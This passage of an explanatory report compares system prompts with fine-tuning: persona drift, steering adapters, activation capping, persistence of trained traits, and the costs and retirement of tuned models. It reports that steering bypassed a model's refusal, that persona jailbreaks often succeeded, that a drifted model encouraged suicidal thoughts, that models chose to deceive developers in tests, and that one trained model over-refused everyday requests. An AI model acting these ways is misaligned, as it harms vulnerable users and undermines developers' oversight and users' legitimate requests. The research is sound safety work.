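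The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Leins and colleagues also suggest that the goal keeps coming up in customer-service conversations, whereas the friend in their conversations never restated the student's persona. Some of the decline may be natural, since a student who has already described losing their homework has little reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest part of the conversation.

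### Repeating the instruction

Leins's team ran 1,200 conversations to find out when an operator should repeat a persona prompt and what the repetition should contain. Some conversations had reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24, while others had them only when the symptom score had moved far enough from its starting value. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8.

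| Message to the model | When | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed turns | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt | Fixed turns | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

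Repeating the full prompt or sending a short reminder only when the model drifted had no reliable advantage over doing so on a fixed schedule. It also took more messages, typically four or five compared with three. Repeating the full prompt worked somewhat better than sending a short reminder.

The messages had a brief effect, partly because the software removed each one after the next reply. With the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points over stretches without a message and hardly changed over stretches with one. Part of that difference comes from the first stretch, when scores fell anyway. A message that stayed in the conversation might have worked for longer.

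Another model wrote the specific corrections by comparing the student's current symptoms with those at the start and describing in a few sentences which to show more or less. These corrections worked best by far, but they were based on the same 18 items that the judges used to score the result, so part of their advantage may come from targeting those items.

*DIAL* (2026) compares an instruction given once, an instruction repeated every turn and a form of trained steering. The method starts from a way to turn an instruction's strength up or down. If x is the request, c the instruction and v a possible next token, the adjusted probability is

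p_α(v) ∝ p(v | x)^(1−α) · p(v | c, x)^α.

α multiplies the instruction's effect on the log-odds between any two tokens. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, at 1 the model behaves as it would with an ordinary prompt, and at 2 the effect on the log-odds doubles. In the invented example near the start, a safety prompt raised the log-odds of refusing from +2 to +4. If a single token decided between refusing and answering, setting α to 2 would raise the log-odds to +6.

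Computing both probabilities for every token is slow, so the researchers trained a small added network, called an adapter, to reproduce the result. The adapter receives the instruction separately and changes the model's internal signals at every token, while the model's own weights stay fixed. They also trained a LoRA version, which takes the instruction from a short line at the start of the model's reply.

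In each test, Gemma-2-9B had to work a given concept into its answers over a ten-turn conversation. Two judge models scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Without any instruction, the score was about 0.16.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, instruction repeated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
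| Adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with the prompt) |

The prompt lost more than half its effect after a single exchange, which a gradual loss of attention doesn't easily explain. The instruction was in the user's first message rather than a system prompt, so Gemma may have treated it as applying only to the first request. Repeating it every turn largely prevented this loss.

The LoRA version faded just as quickly, even though training had changed the model's effective weights. It had learned to respond to a line of text, and that line appeared only once. Training a model to respond to a cue therefore differs from character training, which changes how the model behaves without a cue.

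The adapter lasted longer because it applied the instruction at every token, but it also weakened. It had trained only on single replies, and by turn ten its overall score, which also covers fluency and relevance, was 0.75. When the researchers put earlier, unrelated turns in front of half the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The same change didn't help the LoRA version when its cue appeared only once.

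Strong steering can also bypass a refusal. Phi-4-14B refused to play an evil character when prompted to and scored 0 out of 100 for that persona, but it scored 24.4 with the adapter alone at α = 2.

### Drift in the default persona

A model can drift from its default persona even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its internal signals for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

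Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near their default persona when helping with code or writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Typical causes were users' emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular author's voice.

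The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. This kind of drift therefore seems to depend more on the subject of the conversation than on its length, and returning to practical questions might reverse much of it.

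Drift of this kind can affect what a model will answer. The researchers had each model reply once in an assigned role, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default persona, the more often the model answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the default. In a separate conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

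To limit drift, the team used activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far. If h is the model's internal state at some layer, v the axis (with length 1) and τ the lowest permitted position, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. Suppose, with invented figures, that τ is 5. A reply at position 7 stays as it is, while a reply at position 2 gets 3v added and moves up to 5.

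Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The team chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Capping would also interfere with products in which the model is meant to play a character very different from the assistant.

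### Whether models return to earlier behaviour

Later training can remove even a behaviour that lasts through every conversation. One theory, which *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Ji and colleagues, is that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity. On this view, models that refuse less after ordinary fine-tuning may partly be returning to habits from pretraining.

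A model can return to an old tendency only if some trace of it survives. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found such traces in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. Usable persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model still made it show more of the corresponding trait, although the directions changed considerably over the rest of pretraining (their cosine similarity to the final versions was only about 0.3 at first).

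In the same study, supervised fine-tuning made only impoliteness harder to bring out. Evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out after DPO, and the final round of reinforcement learning added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens or weakens a trait without replacing it. Their results show that old tendencies remain available, which elasticity requires, but not that ordinary training would bring them back, since the researchers added the vectors by hand.

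The experiments by Tice and colleagues give mixed support to the idea of a return. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, changing only what the text said about AI, and tested how often each version chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving a developer, over an acceptable one. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for a version in which about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about AIs behaving well. All four versions then had the same supervised fine-tuning, with about 150,000 safety examples, and the same DPO, with about 26,000 more. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was 34% for the first version and 9% for the second, so the pretraining still made a large difference.

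But the version trained on extra stories about misbehaving AIs started out the worst, at 51%, and after post-training did better than the version trained on ordinary text. Under a simple form of elasticity, it would have returned to its early behaviour. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

### Repeated rounds of training

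Developers often train a new model partly on text from an older one, as OpenAI did when mentions of goblins passed from one ChatGPT model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating this process makes a trait grow. They gave small models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical manner, then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers.

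With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually stayed about the same or faded. When the model was trained on enough examples, the mystical manner lasted for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on small details. A model trained on 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious in later rounds, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. When the models trained on documents instead of conversations, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In those runs the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually produced mostly lucky emojis.

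When each round of DPO continued from the previous model's weights, the traits often grew until they reached an extreme. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so every round rewarded the differences between the two. The traits mostly didn't grow when each round started again from the original model.

DPO's penalty helps explain this. In the continuing version, the penalty measured change from a frozen copy of the previous round's model, so the limit moved with the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trait appears in 5% of replies and the penalty lets each round add 1 to its log-odds. After five continuing rounds, the trait would appear in 89% of replies. If every round started from the original model, the rate would stay at about 13%.

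These results apply to a company that keeps training on its own model's output. They provide little evidence about whether a trait survives training on something unrelated, because each round of the supervised experiments started from the original weights, so a trait could pass to the next round only through the training text. The study also measured traits rather than refusals.

### Training that resists later training

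Some training makes good behaviour harder to remove. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Data targeting these traits made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The team then fine-tuned both the resulting model and a copy from before this reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

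| Test | Copy without reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training offered little protection in medicine, the subject of the harmful fine-tuning, but greatly reduced the damage elsewhere. The good traits may not have been responsible. As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, the comparison model was trained without any of the reinforcement learning, not just without the 5% about traits, so a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

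The protection may also be temporary. When Khursheed's team rewarded character-trained models for giving harmful answers, the models resisted at first but ended up no safer than the original. Jagadeesh's training also made the model more cautious. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for a model trained only on the standard mixture.

### Setting character during pretraining

If tendencies from pretraining last, developers could try to set a model's character at that stage. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Each comment reflected on the document in light of a written constitution and followed a special marker showing that the assistant was speaking. Post-training then used the same marker and a similar voice so that the model would connect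 the persona to its role as a chatbot.

The researchers compared models that had these comments throughout pretraining with models that had them only in the final stage. In models with three billion weights, early exposure led to better choices on a test of the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, while late exposure had little effect on either. But late exposure protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early exposure. Developers who mainly want a model to keep refusing under pressure may therefore not need to include the comments from the start of pretraining.

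Tice's team found that adding documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, even on questions about values. One study used stories about AIs, while the other used comments in the assistant's own voice. They also used different tests, and these differences could explain the disagreement. Model size may also matter, since the advantage of early exposure on Minder's moral dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

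How well both approaches work depends on later training. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the persona from pretraining. Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones.

### The same prompt on a new model

Jagadeesh's team also measured how training changes the effect of a fixed prompt. They compared two models whose training differed only in the 5% about good traits. They put the same persona descriptions before conversations about health and averaged the scores on five tests.

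| Prompt | Standard training | With training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental health adviser | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The careless persona lowered the score by 0.25 in the model without the extra training and by 0.12 in the model with it, while the careful persona raised both models' scores by about 0.09. The extra training thus weakened the harmful prompts but left the helpful one about as effective. Operators can't assume that an update will strengthen or weaken all their prompts alike.

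Models from different companies vary even more. *DIAL* tested six small models on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction ranged from 53.4% for Ministral-8B to 83.4% for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest of the six. Without the instructions, both would have met the requirements less than 10% of the time. The instructions raised the log-odds of success by about 2.5 for Ministral-8B and 3.8 for LFM2.5-1.2B.

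Fine-tuning can reverse a prompt's effect. Lyu's team found that a safety prompt made harmful replies more common in a model that had been fine-tuned with it. A company that moves its system prompt to a new model should therefore retest both the requests it wants answered and those it wants refused.

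## What each method costs

A system prompt adds a small cost to every call. Fine-tuning costs more at the start, and it saves money later only if the trained model works without the prompt and isn't much more expensive to run. At late-2026 prices, a business that spent $5,000 on fine-tuning would typically need millions of calls to recover the money. It may also struggle to find a leading model it can fine-tune.

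### The cost of a prompt

Providers charge by the token, and they charge for the system prompt each time the software requests a reply from the model. In a ten-turn conversation, they charge for it ten times. Prompt caching reduces both the price and the delay, because the provider saves its processing of the opening text and reuses it when another request begins the same way.

The table shows the cost of sending a 2,000-token prompt (about 1,500 words) a million times. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*.

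| Model | Input price per million tokens | Million calls, full price | Million calls, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $16,000 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $8,000 | $400 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $6,000 | $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $4,000 | $200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (from January 2027) | $1.50 | $3,000 | $300 |

The last column leaves out the charge for storing the text. For Claude Opus 5.5, storing text costs $5 per million tokens, and each reuse within the five minutes that the copy lasts costs $0.20 per million. If ten calls share one stored copy, the average price is (5 + 9 × 0.20)/10, or $0.68 per million tokens, which is 17% of the full price. A service with one call every ten minutes would store the prompt again for each call and pay 25% more than without caching.

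Some prompts are too short to cache. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cache only shared openings of at least 4,096 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A 2,000-token prompt would qualify only together with other repeated text, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Reminders that the software inserts late in a conversation, like the ones that slowed drift in the experiment by Leins's team, come after the shared opening, so they are billed at full price when they first appear.

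Prompts now take up little of a model's context window. The 14-conversation prompt that Anthropic tested in 2021 filled four-fifths of the model's window, while a 2,000-token prompt fills 0.2% of a current Claude model's million-token window. Anthropic charges the same rate per token however full the window is.

Someone also has to maintain the prompt. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt feature and its evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so customers now have to keep their prompts in their own code and run their tests with other tools.

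### Which models customers can still fine-tune

As of early December 2026, none of the three leading American developers advertised fine-tuning for its newest models. OpenAI is closing its self-service programme in stages. In May it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training. OpenAI lists training prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025.

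Anthropic's price list doesn't include fine-tuning. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers it for Claude, but in June 2026 its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

The most recent option came on 20 November 2026, when Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model from the generation before Gemini 4. Its announcements of Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen that month don't list tuning among the models' features.

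Microsoft released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in May 2026, with restricted access. By contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can train open-weight models. Google also tunes some of them as a service, including four sizes of its own Gemma 4, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

Most businesses are therefore choosing between prompting a leading model and fine-tuning an older, smaller or open one.

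### The cost of training and serving

Computing for a small fine-tuning job is cheap. The training sets in the open character-training study by Maiya's team averaged about 8 million tokens. At OpenAI's prices, one pass through that much text costs $40 for GPT-4.1 mini and $200 for GPT-4.1. Google Cloud charges by dataset size for each pass, so three passes cost three times as much, and it charges separately for automatic evaluation.

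The data can also be cheap if a model writes it. Generating 8 million tokens with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $80 at the standard output price. Human work costs far more, even for a set as small as the 80 texts a professional wrote for Solaiman and Dennison.

Serving the trained model can cost more than serving the original. PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide, lists the ordinary GPT-4.1 mini prices as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. A fine-tuned version costs twice as much. For tuned Gemini models, Google Cloud charges the ordinary price on its global service, which can process a request in any region, and 1.5 times that price on services tied to a region. A European business that must keep its data in the EU would pay the higher rate.

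Google can probably charge the ordinary price for a tuned model because its tuning trains a small adapter, as LoRA does, so many customers can share one copy of the main weights. Microsoft's cloud customers also pay a daily hosting charge for a tuned model, whether or not anyone uses it, according to the cost-management company nOps.

Fine-tuning can also make each call cheaper by shortening the output. In its guidance for Gemini 2.5, Google Cloud recommends turning a tuned model's reasoning off or down, because the training examples contain only answers. That saves tokens, but it could make the model handle sensitive content less well, since methods such as deliberative alignment depend on that reasoning.

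### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Let t be the number of prompt tokens that fine-tuning saves on each call, p the price per token, d the extra cost of serving the tuned model on each call, and F the one-off cost of training and testing. Over N calls, the prompt costs N·t·p, while fine-tuning costs F + N·d. The two are equal when N(t·p − d) = F, so the break-even number of calls is

N = F / (t·p − d).

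If d equals t·p, using the tuned model saves no money on any call and never recovers F. If d exceeds t·p, every call adds to the loss.

Suppose that fine-tuning replaces a 2,000-token prompt, that each call has 300 other input tokens and a 300-token reply, and that F is $5,000, mostly for staff who prepare the data and read test replies. Of these assumed figures, F is the least certain. The prices are real, and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash is its standard rate from January 2027.

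| Model | Prompt | Prompt cost per 1,000 calls | Extra serving cost per 1,000 calls | Break-even calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Full price | $0.80 | $0.60 | 25 million |
| | Cached | $0.20 | $0.60 | Never |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, global | Full price | $3.00 | $0 | 1.7 million |
| | Cached | $0.30 | $0 | 16.7 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, US or EU | Full price | $3.30 | $1.49 | 2.8 million |
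| | Cached | $0.33 | $1.49 | Never |

Caching makes fine-tuning much harder to justify on cost. It multiplies the break-even point by ten for the global Gemini service and means fine-tuning never breaks even in the other two cases. Long replies have a similar effect wherever the tuned model costs more per token. With replies of more than 425 tokens, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would never recover its cost, even against an uncached prompt.

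If F covered only the $40 of training, the break-even point for GPT-4.1 mini at full price would fall from 25 million calls to 200,000. A developer who counts only the provider's training bill could badly underestimate how long fine-tuning takes to pay off. But a new prompt also needs testing, so F should include only the testing that fine-tuning adds.

A daily hosting charge creates a second threshold. If a tuned model saved $1 per 1,000 calls and hosting cost $40 a day (both invented figures), the business would need more than 40,000 calls a day to recover any of F.

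The formula holds only if both methods produce the same behaviour, and they often don't. In the CoSAlign experiments, for example, training scored twice as high as the best prompt. If training prevents m bad replies per call and each would cost b to deal with, the saving per call becomes t·p − d + b·m. With a cached prompt, the tuned GPT-4.1 mini loses $0.40 per 1,000 calls. If it prevented one bad reply in every 1,000 calls, and each would have cost $1 to deal with, it would save $0.60 per 1,000 calls and break even after 8.3 million calls. If training added bad replies, as ordinary fine-tuning often does, m would be negative and the tuned model would save less or lose more than the table shows.

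Evidence on the size of m at a given cost is poor. None of the experiments above that compare prompting with training on restricted content gave the two methods equal budgets. CoSAlign's training used 122,000 pairs of replies, while the best prompt it was compared with had only a few worked examples. With the same money, a developer could have tried many more prompts or paid for a second call to check each reply. Google Cloud recommends tuning when prompts give inconsistent results, but its examples are mostly general tasks, such as classification and summaries in a fixed format. It also mentions chatbots that follow a persona, but doesn't compare costs or measure refusals.

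### Testing and undoing a change

A business can undo a prompt edit in minutes by restoring the old text, but noticing the problem can take much longer. Grok's faulty update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours. The damage from a mistake depends on how many calls go through before someone restores the old prompt, and it can be large when the prompt reaches every customer at once.

Switching back to an earlier model can be just as quick if the business has kept it and the provider still runs it. Google Cloud supports saved checkpoints for tuned versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Correcting the fault takes longer because it requires new data, another round of training and more tests. OpenAI therefore used a prompt to suppress its models' goblin habit. After 6 January 2027, customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 will have to use a prompt too or abandon the model, because they can't train a corrected version.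 A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall downloaded copies.

Fine-tuning also requires more tests. After editing a prompt, a business needs to test the model only with the new prompt. Asking each of the 440 questions in SORRY-Bench three times would produce 1,320 replies. A tuned model also needs tests under other prompts and, as the R1 1776 case showed, at the precision customers will use. Repeating this test under four system prompts at two precisions would produce 10,560 replies, eight times as many.

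At the tuned GPT-4.1 mini price, generating 10,560 replies of 300 tokens would cost about $10. But automated judges make mistakes, especially with evasive answers, so a person should read a sample. Reading one reply in ten at a minute each would take nearly 18 hours. A business that cares about one category would also need many more questions on it than SORRY-Bench's ten. It would need to test for over-refusal and general ability too, since character training lowered general ability in some models. Fraser's team found that such testing can get an account flagged.

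### When the base model is retired

A tuned model usually lasts only as long as the model it came from. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every version customers have tuned. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini at the start of December would have about six weeks to reach the 25 million calls in the example, or more than half a million a day. OpenAI announced the shutdown three months ahead, although its current policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models.

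GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months. If Gemini 3.8 Flash lasted as long, a business would need to make about 26,000 calls a day from the model's first day to reach the 16.7 million at which fine-tuning becomes cheaper than a cached prompt.

When a fine-tuned model is retired, its replacement may not support fine-tuning. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who ran a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a commercial service asked how to migrate before a shutdown planned for June 2026. At the time of the post, Google did not yet offer tuning for any Gemini 3 model. OpenAI suggests replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which isn't on OpenAI's list of models that can be fine-tuned. Customers who follow that suggestion will have to use a prompt to get the behaviour they had trained.

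Microsoft lets existing customers continue training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and it supports tuned models after the base models retire, according to its post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

A prompt is easier to move to a new model than fine-tuning is, but it still has to be retested. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the replies, delay and cost before switching. A business that has fine-tuned a model has to make the same comparison and pay for training again, though it can reuse its data if it finds another model to train.
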